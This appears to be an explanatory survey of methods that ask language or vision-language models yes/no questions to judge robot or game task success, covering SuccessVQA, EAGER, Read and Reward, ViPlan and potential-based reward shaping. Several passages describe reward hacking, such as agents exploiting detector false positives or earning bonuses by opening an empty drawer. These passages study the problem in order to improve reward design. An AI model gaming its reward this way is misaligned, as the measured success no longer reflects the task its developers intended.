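# Judging task success by asking a language or vision-language model a set of questions

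## Replacing one verdict with several questions

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase the total reward over time. For a robot told to tidy a kitchen, the obvious reward is 1 if it did the job and 0 if it did not. The hard part is judging thousands of attempts without a person watching. One family of methods uses a language model or a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images or video together with text and answers in text, to make this judgement. These methods break the goal into short questions about observable facts, such as "is the drawer open?", and compute a reward or a success verdict from the answers.

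### Why the reward is hard to write down

A sparse reward is given only when the task is finished. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) gives the example of long robot tasks, where success registers only after a full sequence of reaching, grasping and placing. An untrained robot may never complete that sequence by chance. If it does, the single reward of 1 at the end doesn't indicate which of several hundred movements mattered. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, for instance for bringing the hand closer to the cup. The learner gets more information this way, but someone has to design the reward.

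In a simulator, at least the sparse version is easy. *LIBERO* (2023), a set of simulated robot tasks, describes each task in a file that lists objects, regions with their coordinates, and a formal goal. *From Reasoning to Action* (Espinola, Zhang and Xiang, 2026) had six frontier AI models steer a simulated arm through ten of these tasks, among them "put the black bowl in the bottom drawer of the cabinet and close it". After every control step, LIBERO's checker compares the goal with the simulator's record of where everything is. The AI model controlling the arm receives two small camera images and twelve numbers about the arm, but not that record, and it must decide when to stop. In one episode, Claude Opus 5.5 had to put the alphabet soup and the tomato sauce in a basket. It declared the task done with the tomato sauce and a bottle of ketchup in the basket and the soup still on the table.

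A real kitchen has no record of object positions. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes reward programming as simple when ground-truth state is available and significantly harder in a room without instruments. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) explain that the programmer must either build the perception system that learning from images was supposed to make unnecessary or add sensors to the environment. They avoided both by having a person label a tiny fraction of the states the robot visited, which was enough for the robot to learn to place books and drape cloth within one to four hours of real interaction. But a person still had to label examples for each task.

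### One question for the whole task

A success detector is a model or program that decides whether a task was completed. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, proposed using a VLM as one by treating success detection as visual question answering, which they called SuccessVQA. A template turns the instruction into a question, such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?", and the model looks at a short clip and answers yes or no. A whole-task question is a single question like this that covers the entire task.

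Human raters labeled the training data by watching recorded attempts and marking the frame at which the task first counted as done. When the raters disagreed, Du and colleagues used the majority vote to decide whether the attempt had succeeded and the median of the marked frames as the moment of success. They cut each recording into eight-frame clips, paired each clip with the question, and set the correct answer to yes if the clip ended in a state of success. They then fine-tuned Flamingo, a three-billion-parameter VLM, updating the layers that process images and leaving the language layers unchanged.

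They did this in three domains: a simulated household, a real robot arm that inserts gears into a basket and removes them, and Ego4D, a collection of videos that people filmed with head-mounted cameras while washing dishes or gardening. In the first two, the baseline was a detector that other engineers had built specifically for that domain. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successful attempts and the accuracy on failed ones, so guessing scores 50%.

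The main result is that the fine-tuned Flamingo generalised better than the purpose-built detectors to new household tasks and a new camera angle. On household tasks absent from the training data (arranging objects in a square, say, when training had covered only arcs and triangles), the purpose-built detector fell to 49.9%, about chance, while Flamingo reached 59.3%. On the gear tasks, switching to a camera on the other side of the basket lowered the purpose-built detectors' scores by 11.5 to 48.3 percentage points, depending on the task, and Flamingo's by 4.0 to 7.8. Under the familiar camera, the purpose-built detectors scored higher than Flamingo on all six gear tasks. On Ego4D, Flamingo scored 99% on the clips it had trained on and 62% on unseen clips.

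So the VLM degraded less, which is useful, but 59.3% is a poor basis for a reward. Human raters, who do not always agree with one another, score about 88% on the household measure. Du and colleagues wrote that the method needed plenty of fine-tuning data from the target domain, and that anyone training policies with such a detector should first study the effects of its errors. The VLM was a small model from 2023, and benchmarks such as FailBench now test newer ones.

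Recent papers still ask a single question about the whole task. *RoboJev* (2026) gives a VLM ten evenly spaced frames from the main camera, plus the last image from every other camera, and obtains one probability that the robot had completed the instruction by the end. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) provides one image from before completion and one from after, and asks which of the two states the current image belongs to. A method that splits the question into several has to outperform detectors like these.

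### Splitting a drawer task

Take the instruction "put the cup in the drawer and close it", given to a robot arm facing a cabinet. The whole-task question is "did the robot put the cup in the drawer and close it?" The alternative is a list of auxiliary questions, each with a yes/no or short answer and each about one part of the task:

- Is the drawer open?
- Is the gripper holding the cup?
- Is the cup inside the drawer?
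- Is the drawer closed?

The fact that a question asks about is a condition. Papers also use the words predicate, proposition, subgoal and criterion for it.

Even with this short list, the answers to all four questions cannot be yes for a single image, because the drawer cannot be open and closed at once. The open drawer and the held cup are intermediate steps, and a robot that found the drawer already open would not need to open it. The instruction requires only that the cup be inside and the drawer shut.

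Closing the drawer hides the cup, so the final image can't confirm that both requirements were met. It shows the same cabinet front whether the robot put the cup in the drawer or knocked it behind the cabinet and then shut an empty drawer. No VLM can tell these attempts apart from that image alone. *RADAR* (2026), a system for collecting robot data automatically, converts each command into a question about the final image, which is sensible for an apple on a plate. For the drawer, the judge needs an earlier frame that shows the cup in the open drawer just before it closes, and must also know that the cup did not come out again in between. Supplying more frames helps only if they include that moment. Ten evenly spaced frames from a one-minute attempt are nearly seven seconds apart, so they may miss it.

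The designer of such a judge has to choose the questions, what answers them, the evidence used to answer them, and the combination rule, which turns the answers into a single reward or verdict. The questions might come from a person, an instruction manual, or a language model that reads the task description. The answers might come from a VLM that sees the last frame, a whole clip, or the current frame beside reference images. In *RM-VLM* (2026), each question comes with two reference frames, one in which the condition holds and one in which it does not.

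### Wrong answers and missing questions

A yes/no answer can be wrong in two ways, with different consequences. The true positive rate is how often the model answers yes when the condition holds, and the false positive rate is how often it answers yes when the condition does not hold. Balanced accuracy averages the true positive rate with one minus the false positive rate, so it may not show that a detector makes one kind of error much more often than the other.

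*Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* (Luo, 2024) reports both kinds of error for MiniGPT-4, an open VLM that Luo fine-tuned to judge whether a robot had swept a cloth to one side of a table. With 25 training recordings, the model had a true positive rate of 92% and a false positive rate of 2%. When Luo rotated, cropped, blurred and otherwise altered the test images, balanced accuracy dropped from 95% to 75% because the model missed about half of the real successes, though it classified no failures as successes. Rewording the question lowered balanced accuracy by one point.

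In training, false positives usually do more harm than false negatives. A detector that withholds deserved rewards slows learning, and it can do more damage if it always rejects one valid way of doing the task. But if a detector reliably answers yes by mistake when the arm is in a certain pose in front of the drawer, the agent will tend to find that pose through trial and error and repeat it. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

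The effect of wrong answers on the final verdict depends on the rule for combining answers. The strictest common rule, all-must-hold, returns success only if every answer is yes. An attempt that violates one condition therefore passes no more often than the false positive rate of the question about that condition. But a single wrong no is enough to reject a genuine success. With ten questions, each with a true positive rate of 95% and independent errors, a genuine success passes only about 60% of the time, since $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. In practice, the errors are probably not independent, because an arm that blocks the camera can affect several answers at once.

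A weighted average is more forgiving. With $c_i = 1$ for a yes and $0$ for a no, and a weight $w_i$ for each question, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

With several questions, one wrong answer changes the reward only by that question's share of the weight. But if the judge credits each condition when it first holds, a robot can earn the reward for the drawer questions by opening and closing an empty drawer, regardless of what happens to the cup.

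Neither rule can fix a coverage gap, which is a task requirement that no question in the list covers. If the list omits "is the cup inside the drawer?", the empty drawer passes even though every remaining answer is correct. Other gaps are harder to spot, such as the four questions above not covering whether it was the right cup or whether the cup was broken. A VLM asked a single question about the whole task could, at least in principle, notice a broken cup, but a fixed list gives it no way to report problems that the questions don't cover.

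### Partial credit that leaves the goal alone

Answers about single conditions can also help with the sparse-reward problem, because the agent can get a small reward for each condition it achieves. Adding intermediate rewards to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and it can easily go wrong. Klassen (2016) gives an example in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward followed by a step back nets $(-1+3)+(-1)=+1$. Without discounting, repeating those two steps forever earns more than reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 bicycle simulation in which the experimenters rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. A robot that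 gets a bonus every time it opens a drawer has the same incentive to keep opening it.

The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Assign to every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which expresses how promising the state looks. When action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$, add to the ordinary reward the term

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

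where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent receives the potential of a state on arrival and gives it back on leaving. Over an episode of $T$ steps the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential of the final state is zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains of the added reward. This term depends only on the starting state, so it shifts every policy's total by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The final potential needs to be zero because, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, no later step can cancel it, and an uncancelled remainder could favour the wrong policy. In Klassen's bicycle example, the potential-based version subtracts 3 points for the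 step back, so the agent now loses 2 points each time round the loop. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment.

For the drawer task, $\Phi$ could be the number of stages completed so far. Klassen's slides describe a similar experiment in a grid world, where the agent must collect flags in order and the potential rises with each flag. The robot gets partial credit as it completes stages, which gives it a signal to learn from. But if it stops with the cup in an open drawer, its total shaping reward over the episode is no higher than that of a robot that never moved.

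Because $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, a VLM that fills it with mistaken answers guides the agent poorly but doesn't change the goal. This protection has conditions that a question-based system can easily break. The agent must give back the same number on leaving a state that it received on reaching it; Bahrpeyma points out that the two no longer cancel if only one is recomputed later. The state must also contain whatever $\Phi$ depends on. To check that the cup went in before the drawer closed, the system needs a record of past events, for instance in a reward machine, a finite automaton that tracks progress through a task and gives reward when conditions trigger its transitions. Most important, the theorem covers only a bonus added to an existing task reward. When the VLM's answers are the only reward, as they usually are for a robot in an uninstrumented kitchen, they define the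 goal, mistakes included, and the theorem offers no protection.

### What splitting should gain and cost

The case for splitting the verdict is based on the idea that smaller questions are easier to answer. "Is the drawer open?" concerns one object and one visible fact, while the whole-task question covers several facts and their order. If the idea is right, the individual answers should be more accurate, but the verdict that combines them may not be. Splitting also yields partial credit, but *D&A* (2026) gets this without a list of conditions by prompting a VLM directly for percentage progress at each moment of a video. A single question can also be improved without splitting it, for example by writing the success criteria into it, as *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) does.

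Asking several questions can also help locate a failure. If the first "no" in a list of answers is to "is the gripper holding the cup?", the reader at least knows where to look. *RoboJev* describes its single probability as neither a measure of progress nor an explanation. *MotorMind* (2026) tests VLMs with 240 questions about local decisions in robot tasks. It separates choosing the next action from judging progress and judging completion, because one success flag per episode would blur different failures together. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of this blurring in world models, which are learned simulators that predict what a robot's camera would show next. A robot collecting laundry might drop the cloth, while in the simulated version it grabs the basket instead. Both attempts count as failures, but they need different repairs. In one of the benchmark's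 two simulated settings, all seven world models tracked the stage of failure poorly across robot policies, including the model that best tracked success rates.

Asking several questions also creates more chances for error, can miss requirements that nobody turned into a question, and requires more queries. Checking four conditions separately on each of a hundred frames takes 400 queries, whereas one whole-task prompt can cover the full clip. Du and colleagues found a large VLM computationally demanding to run during training even with a single question per clip.

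Whether these gains outweigh the drawbacks is best tested by asking the same model both the list of questions and the whole-task question about the same footage. The comparison still depends on how the whole-task question is worded. *RM-VLM* asks the model for the first frame at which all sub-goals have been achieved, so the model may already do some of the splitting itself.

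## EAGER and Read and Reward: questions drawn from text

If a person has to write new auxiliary questions for every task, an automatic judge saves much less work. Two early systems took their questions from existing text. EAGER (2022) turns the agent's instruction into fill-in-the-blank questions about what the agent has done. Read and Reward (2023) uses an Atari game's manual to find out which events in the game are good or bad. Neither asks a general-purpose VLM about footage, so their results are not evidence of how well current models answer such questions.

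### Subtasks that a person had to choose

EAGER was a response to ELLA, a system from the year before. Both papers report experiments in BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms with boxes, balls, keys and doors in six colours. The agent sees only part of the grid and receives an instruction in a simple artificial language, such as "put the red ball next to the blue box". BabyAI checks success exactly, so the reward is reliable, but it is also sparse. An agent that succeeds after $N$ steps, out of at most $H$, receives $1-0.9N/H$, and an agent that fails receives nothing.

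*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) adds a bonus for completing simpler instructions on the way to finishing a task. For "put the red ball next to the green key", one such instruction is "go to the red ball". One classifier predicts whether the agent has just completed a simple instruction, which amounts to answering a yes/no question about the current state. A second classifier learns during training to predict whether that instruction is relevant to the task. Whenever the agent solves a task, ELLA records which simple instructions it completed on the way, and over repeated successes keeps only those completed every time.

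ELLA takes a lot of preparation. A person has to decide which family of simple instructions to use ("go to" for placing objects, "pick up" for unlocking doors), and the first classifier needed 15,000 positive and negative examples for each low-level task. Mirchandani and colleagues tested ELLA on six tasks and found that agents learned faster with it on four of them. It made no difference on a task set that consisted mostly of going to the right object. The gain was marginal on Sequence, where the agent must do two things in a stated order. Sequence has over 1.5 million possible instructions, so the agent rarely gets the same one twice, and ELLA has few repeated successes to compare.

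### Masking words of the instruction

Carta, Oudeyer and colleagues (2022), in *EAGER*, wanted to get the intermediate objectives without that preparation. They adapted a method for testing automatic summaries, which generates questions from the original text and checks whether a model can answer them from the summary alone. In EAGER, the instruction replaces the original text, and the agent's trajectory (everything it has observed and done so far) replaces the summary.

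To generate the questions, EAGER masks one word of the instruction at a time. "Put the red ball next to the blue box" gives four questions:

- Put the [blank] ball next to the blue box.
- Put the red [blank] next to the blue box.
- Put the red ball next to the [blank] box.
- Put the red ball next to the blue [blank].

The instruction contains the masked words, so nobody has to write an answer key. Ordinary language-processing tools can choose the nouns and adjectives to mask automatically.

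After every step, EAGER has a question-answering model try to fill in the blank in each remaining question. The model receives the masked sentence and the trajectory so far, and returns a probability for every possible answer, including "no answer". If the most probable answer is the masked word, the agent receives a bonus proportional to that probability and EAGER removes the question. Otherwise, the agent gets no bonus and the question stays on the list. Removing the question prevents the agent from collecting the same bonus again at later steps, since the model sees the whole trajectory and could keep giving the same correct answer.

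In symbols, let $Q_t$ be the questions remaining at step $t$, $w_q$ the word masked in question $q$, $\hat a_q$ the model's most probable answer, and $p(\hat a_q \mid q,\tau_t)$ its probability given the trajectory $\tau_t$. The bonus is

$$b_t=\lambda\sum_{q\in Q_t}\mathbf 1[\hat a_q=w_q]\;p(\hat a_q\mid q,\tau_t),$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. Before the final step the agent receives $r_t+b_t$, the task reward plus the bonus. If it succeeds at step $N$, it has to give back everything it received in bonuses:

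$$r'_N=r_N-\sum_{t<N}\gamma^{\,t-N}\,b_t.$$

The factor $\gamma^{t-N}$ is greater than 1. It increases each repayment just enough to offset the discounting between step $t$ and step $N$, so a successful episode ends up worth exactly what it would have been worth without bonuses. (A bonus earned at step $N$ itself cancels immediately.)

Carta and colleagues made the bonus proportional to confidence to favour simple trajectories. A roundabout attempt should be harder to interpret, so the model's confidence in its answer should be lower and the bonus smaller. But only the confidence at the first correct answer counts. If the model first gives the correct answer, "red", at step 6 with a probability of 0.4, the agent gains nothing by making the answer more obvious at step 10.

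### The red ball and the blue box, step by step

For placing an object within one room, Carta and colleagues set $H=128$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=2.4$, and multiplied BabyAI's reward by 20. Suppose that the agent picks up the red ball at step 8 and the model fills in "red" with probability 0.8 and "ball" with 0.9. The bonus is $2.4\times1.7=4.08$. At step 18 the agent reaches the blue box with the ball, and the model fills in "blue" with 0.6 and "box" with 0.7, for a bonus of 3.12. At step 20 the agent puts the ball down beside the box. BabyAI pays $20\,(1-0.9\times20/128)\approx17.19$, and EAGER subtracts

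$$4.08\times0.99^{-12}+3.12\times0.99^{-2}\approx7.79,$$

which leaves 9.40. Discounted to the start of the episode, the three payments add up to 14.06, the same as 17.19 at step 20 with no bonuses at all.

Now suppose that the agent stands beside the box holding the ball until time runs out. It has failed, but it keeps both bonuses, worth 6.37 after discounting. Potential-based shaping would have subtracted them. ELLA also lets the agent keep its bonuses after a failure. Mirchandani and colleagues explain that if bonuses were subtracted after failures as well as successes, every failed episode would total zero, which could cancel much of the help that the bonuses give an agent that has not yet succeeded.

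The exception means that the bonuses must be small enough for no failure to pay more than a success by the best policy. With $k$ questions, a failed episode can collect at most $\lambda k$, so it is sufficient that

$$\lambda<\frac{\gamma^{H}r_H}{k},$$

where $r_H$ is the reward for succeeding at the last possible moment. In the example this gives a limit of about 0.14. Carta and colleagues used 2.4, about 17 times as much, on the assumption that a trained agent needs at most 40 steps. If some room required 60 steps, success would be worth 6.3 after discounting, while an agent that had earned four full-confidence bonuses by step 30 and then did nothing would keep 7.1. Such layouts are probably rare in a room of eight by eight tiles, but in a larger environment the designer would need to know how long the task takes before choosing $\lambda$.

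Carta and colleagues also trained an agent whose bonuses were never deducted from its reward afterward. It learned faster at first but plateaued at a lower reward. So deducting the bonuses slows early learning but prevents them from distorting the final policy, at least on the one task where they tried this.

### What the answering model had learned

Carta and colleagues trained the answering model on demonstrations from the scripted program that BabyAI supplies to solve its tasks. They collected 7,500 demonstrations for each of four kinds of task: opening doors, picking up objects, placing one object next to another, and doing two of these in sequence. The model cannot answer questions about anything outside BabyAI.

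EAGER trained its question-answering model to output "no answer" by pairing some trajectories with questions from a different instruction. For example, the program carries out "take the red box next to the blue ball", but the question is "take the red [blank] next to the blue key". The program did take a red box, but not next to a blue key, so the right output is "no answer", not "box". EAGER favored pairs of instructions that share many words, because those are harder to tell apart. Removing the "no answer" option slowed the agent's learning, as did replacing the confidence-weighted bonus with a fixed one.

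An agent early in training moves much less neatly than a scripted program, so a model trained only on neat demonstrations gave "no answer" too often, and the agent received hardly any bonuses. Carta and colleagues therefore made the program take some random actions, up to 80% of its steps in the noisiest demonstrations, and kept only the attempts that still succeeded. This made the agent learn faster, but the model's training data still contained no failed attempts. The data paired successful trajectories with either the right question or the wrong one, and did not include cases such as an agent picking up the red ball, carrying it to the blue box and leaving without putting it down.

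Carta and colleagues write that training on successful demonstrations prevents reward hacking, because the model will give "no answer" to a trajectory that does not make sense. Their evidence for this is limited. They looked at a hundred trajectories in which the model could have guessed the missing word, for instance because the only box in the room was red, and found none where it did so at the very start. This rules out the simplest shortcut, but it is weaker evidence about what an agent might find after millions of attempts.

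EAGER doesn't need anyone to choose subtasks or label when they end, but it does need 30,000 successful demonstrations, so Carta and colleagues' claim that it removes the need for expert input is open to question. In BabyAI, an existing program that solves the tasks can supply the demonstrations. Carta and colleagues also checked whether the demonstrations could have trained the agent directly. A policy trained to imitate them completed none of the placing tasks, for which earlier work had needed at least 244,000 demonstrations. The same 30,000 were enough to train a model to recognise the behaviour, which is a good argument for using scarce demonstrations to train a judge.

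### Results in BabyAI

Carta and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four tasks: placing an object in one room, placing an object across two rooms, unlocking a door, and Sequence. They compared EAGER with ELLA, PPO without a bonus, and RIDE, which uses no language and rewards the agent for actions that change its surroundings a lot. They ran each method four times on each task.

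On the two placing tasks and the unlocking task, EAGER learned about as fast as ELLA or faster, and it did better than RIDE. Carta and colleagues give exact final scores only for unlocking, on a scale where 1 is the maximum:

| Method | Final average reward, unlocking a door |
|---|---|
| EAGER | 0.8903 |
| ELLA | 0.8765 |
| RIDE | 0.8761 |
| PPO without a bonus | 0.8747 |

These differences are small. If every attempt succeeded, a gap of 0.0138 between EAGER and ELLA would mean that the EAGER agent opened the door in roughly 16 steps instead of 18. PPO without any bonus did nearly as well. Carta and colleagues report a p-value of about $10^{-31}$ for the difference between EAGER and ELLA, which is hard to reconcile with only four runs per method. If the standard deviations they give (0.011 and 0.0006) describe the spread between runs, the same test on four runs per method gives a p-value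 of about 0.09. They presumably counted many points along each learning curve as separate samples. The better argument for EAGER is that it matched ELLA without hand-picked subtasks, and the learning curves support that.

On Sequence, EAGER was behind ELLA when the planned training time ran out, but in a longer run it moved clearly ahead after about 650 million frames. Until then, both agents succeeded mostly on the roughly half of instructions that didn't involve placing one object next to another. Carta and colleagues suggest that ELLA was slower on the rest because its relevance classifier learns only from successes, which were rare on the difficult instructions. EAGER has its questions from the first episode, but early in training its model gave "no answer" for most of the agent's disordered trajectories, so ELLA started faster.

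### How good the answers had to be

EAGER's answering model was often wrong. On Sequence, it filled in 74% of the blanks correctly for instructions it had seen in training and 67% for new ones. To find out how much errors matter, Carta and colleagues saved versions of the model with different accuracies at several stages of its training, then used each version to train agents on the one-room placing task. The agents learned at similar speeds as long as the model answered more than 56% of test questions correctly.

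This is encouraging, but it depends on features that many later systems lack. BabyAI's own check still decides whether the agent succeeded, and EAGER subtracts the agent's bonuses when it succeeds. A wrong answer can therefore waste the agent's time, but it cannot make a failure count as a success. The model also tries the unanswered questions again at every step, so a missed answer usually only delays the bonus.

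Like balanced accuracy, a success rate doesn't distinguish between the model's two kinds of mistake, which here are a wrong "no answer" and a lucky guess. Carta and colleagues found that the weaker models guessed more, and that agents learned faster with the stronger ones, which gave no answer until the trajectory contained evidence for one.

Even the finished model seems to have guessed a lot. Across a hundred trajectories, Carta and colleagues counted how many attempts it needed to find the right word, starting from its first output other than "no answer". For "put the red ball next to the blue box", it averaged 4.37 attempts for the first colour, 2.55 for the first object, 1.69 for the second colour and 1.25 for the second object. BabyAI has six colours, and trying them in random order without repeats would take 3.5 attempts on average. Wrong answers carry no penalty, so the bonus for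 the first colour probably often came more from the model's repeated guesses than from anything the agent had done. The model needed far fewer attempts for the later words, when it had a longer trajectory to work from.

### No question about "next to"

The four questions cover the colours and the objects, but none covers "put" or "next to", because the rule masks only nouns and adjectives. Together, those missing words distinguish the task from merely visiting a red ball and a blue box.

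Carta and colleagues say they applied this rule in their experiments, and the question counts they list mostly match it. They list four questions for placing an object and two for "open the green door". For Sequence they list up to nine, although two placing instructions contain only eight nouns and adjectives. The ninth could be "before" or "after", but they don't explain it, and they write elsewhere that splitting the goal this way loses the order of the tasks.

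The words that EAGER leaves unmasked stay in the question, so the model could in principle give "no answer" until the ball is next to the box. But its training did little to encourage this. Every placing demonstration ended with one object next to another, so the model never had to distinguish "next to" from "near" or "on the other side of the room". Masking "next to" as well would not have helped much, because those are the only words that fit between the two objects in BabyAI's placing instructions, and the model could fill them in without using the trajectory. For a question about the relation to be useful, the training data must include examples where the relation fails.

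In BabyAI the gap does little harm, since the environment checks where the ball ended up. It would matter much more for "put the cup in the drawer and close it". Masking the nouns gives two questions, with the answers "cup" and "drawer", and a robot that waved the cup in front of the drawer might earn both bonuses. It would be worth masking "close" too, because "open" would also fit there, and the model would have to look at the drawer to decide.

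### Asking a game manual what is good

Some tasks have no instruction to mask but do have a document that explains them. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) used the printed manuals of Atari games. One example is Skiing, in which the player steers down a slope between pairs of flags while avoiding trees. A person can understand the game easily, but a leading reinforcement learning system had needed 80 billion frames to learn it. Wu and colleagues reasoned that an agent might learn faster if it knew what the manual explains.

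Their system, Read and Reward, has two language modules. The first one extracts the relevant parts of the manual, which is two or three pages long and full of things like trademark notices. It uses RoBERTa, a language model that answers a question about a text by selecting a passage from it. For each candidate passage, the model estimates the probability that the answer starts at the first word and the probability that it ends at the last word, and it picks the passage with the highest product. The module puts four general questions to every manual:

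- What is the objective of the game?
- How to succeed in the game?
- How to score at the game?
- Who are your enemies?

It also picks ten important objects from the manual using a word-frequency measure and asks, for each one, "What happens when the player hit a [object]?" For a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, the answer is "She gets gobbled up".

The second module is Macaw, a larger question-answering model. It receives the questions and answers from the first module as context, followed by one more question: "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" If Macaw scores "yes" higher than "no", the system sets the reward for hitting that object to +5. If "no" scores higher, it sets the reward to −5. This second step is necessary because manuals often leave the reader to infer whether hitting an object is good or bad. For example, the Skiing manual explains that hitting an obstacle slows the player down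 and that the aim is to finish quickly, but it never states that hitting a tree is bad.

Neither language model processes the game's images. A separate rule registers a hit and gives the reward when the rectangle around an object overlaps the rectangle around the player. For Skiing, Wu and colleagues worked from the screen image, using one model to find objects, another to name them, and a tracker to keep the names stable from frame to frame. This system made mistakes when objects were close together, which is when hits occur. In one frame it missed a collision because it merged the skier and a tree into a single object labelled "tree". For the three other games, Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, they instead calculated object positions from the game's memory.

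### Scores with and without the manual

In Skiing, the agent with the manual scored about 60% better than random play and beat the same algorithm without the manual. It scored well below Agent57, a much heavier system, but used less than a tenth as many frames.

For Tennis, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, Wu and colleagues withheld the score until the end of each game to make the reward sparse. They trained four learning algorithms with and without the manual. In each cell, the first number is the game score without it and the second is the score with it:

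| Learning algorithm | Tennis | Ms. Pac-Man | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | −23 → −5 | 452 → 580 | 2 → 14 |
| PPO | −23 → −6 | 204 → 253 | 2 → 9 |
| R2D1 | −23 → −1 | 2,116 → 3,115 | 2 → 10 |
| Agent57 | −23 → 0 | 708 → 1,000 | 2 → 38 |

The manual helped in all twelve comparisons. A second set of results, averaged over three runs for the first three algorithms, mostly agrees. In this set, A2C gains less from the manual in Ms. Pac-Man, scoring 455 with it and 387 without it, with a standard deviation of about 65 for each. A2C's Breakout score with the manual is 14 in the first set but −4.5 in the second. The negative score is probably a misprint, because Breakout awards points for hitting bricks and never deducts any.

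It is less clear how much language contributed to these gains. The agents without the manual received one number at the end of each game, while those with it received frequent feedback, which in these three games used exact object positions read from the game's memory. The language models contributed only a plus or a minus to the reward for each kind of object. A person could write that list in a minute, so the useful comparison would be between the list from the manual and one written by hand or with random signs. When Wu and colleagues left the ordinary, frequent game score in place, the manual no longer improved the final score, although they report that it still made training faster.

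Replacing the official manual with Wikipedia's short description of the game gave the same scores in every case. Since the text affects the reward only through the signs, two sources that produce the same signs should give the same result. The extraction can therefore be quite rough. For the objective of Skiing, for example, the first module returned a sentence about reaching the bottom of the hill that ended with "Have fun and god bless!"

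Some rules can't be captured by giving each object either a positive or a negative reward. After Ms. Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts turn blue and she can eat them for extra points. The question "Should you hit a ghost if you want to win?" doesn't account for that exception, so the agent gets a reward of −5 for something the game rewards. In Skiing, the player has to pass between two flags, but the system can only register hits, so it rewards the agent for touching a flag. The player loses time for missing a gate, but no question covers this because a miss isn't a hit. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that tracking only hits would fail in three-dimensional games or wherever the same two objects can interact in several ways.

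### What happened and what is desirable

EAGER takes the goal from the instruction and uses questions to check what the agent has done. Read and Reward uses questions to work out what the agent should do, then applies a distance rule to determine what it has done. The drawer task needs answers to both kinds of question, first whether a closed drawer counts towards success and then whether the drawer is closed.

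Mistakes have different effects in the two systems. If Macaw wrongly answers that hitting trees is good, the agent earns +5 for every tree throughout training. Read and Reward doesn't subtract these extra rewards at the end of a successful game, so a reward with the wrong sign can change which policy is best. EAGER subtracts its extra rewards after a success, which limits the effect of errors, and its errors vary from one trajectory to the next. Read and Reward's mistakes are easier to correct, because a person can check ten yes/no answers about a game before training starts. EAGER's model had to answer up to nine questions per step over hundreds of millions of frames, too many for anyone to check more than a small sample.

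## ViPlan: accurate answers and failed tasks

EAGER could tolerate many wrong answers because BabyAI still made the final check. A system that acts directly on the answers has less room for error, and *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) measured how much less. In this benchmark, a VLM answers yes/no questions about images, a planning program treats the answers as facts, and a simulator determines whether the task got done. Each model is scored on the share of questions it answered correctly and the share of tasks the system completed, and the two scores are often far apart.

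### A planner without a camera

A symbolic planner searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the current state to a goal. It works from a list of conditions, each either true or false. Every action has preconditions, which must be true before it can start, and effects, which are the conditions it changes. To put a cup in a drawer, for example, the robot must be holding the cup, and the drawer must be open and within reach. Afterwards the cup is inside and the hand is empty. With a correct list, the planner can find a valid plan, but it can't get the list from a camera image.

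In ViPlan, the VLM supplies the list in four steps:

1. The VLM looks at the first image and answers one question for every condition it can see. A template turns the condition "holding bowl" into "Is the agent holding a bowl?"
2. The planner computes a plan from the answers.
3. Before each action the VLM checks the preconditions, and after the action it checks the effects.
4. If an answer differs from what the planner expected, the VLM goes through the whole list again and the planner makes a new plan.

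Merler and colleagues compared this with a VLM that plans directly. The VLM receives the image, the goal in words, the available actions and a record of what it has tried, and it chooses the next action itself. It never judges whether the task succeeded, which is what the whole-task question in the first section asks, so the comparison doesn't show whether several questions work better than one. ViPlan does show what happens when a system needs many correct answers in the same attempt.

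### Blocks and households

The benchmark has two domains, each with 25 simple, 25 medium and 25 hard tasks. In Blocksworld, the agent rearranges coloured blocks that stand in columns, and the camera's view covers the whole scene. The agent's only action is to move the top block of one column to another column. The hard tasks have six blocks and four columns and take 8 to 15 moves.

In the household domain, a simulated robot cleans out drawers, sorts groceries or puts away toys. The simulator skips the arm movements and jumps to the end of each action, but it picks the object's new position at random, so actions occasionally fail. The camera shows only part of the room, and the simulator gives both kinds of system the correct information about everything out of view.

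Merler and colleagues screened 21 open models and ran the full comparison on the best five, with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Nano and GPT-5.2 for reference. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, so the results say little about the models of late 2026. Averaged over the five open models and four variants of each method, the systems completed these shares of the tasks:

| Role of the VLM | Blocksworld | Household |
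|---|---|---|
| Answers questions for a symbolic planner | 46% | 5% |
| Plans directly | 9% | 34% |

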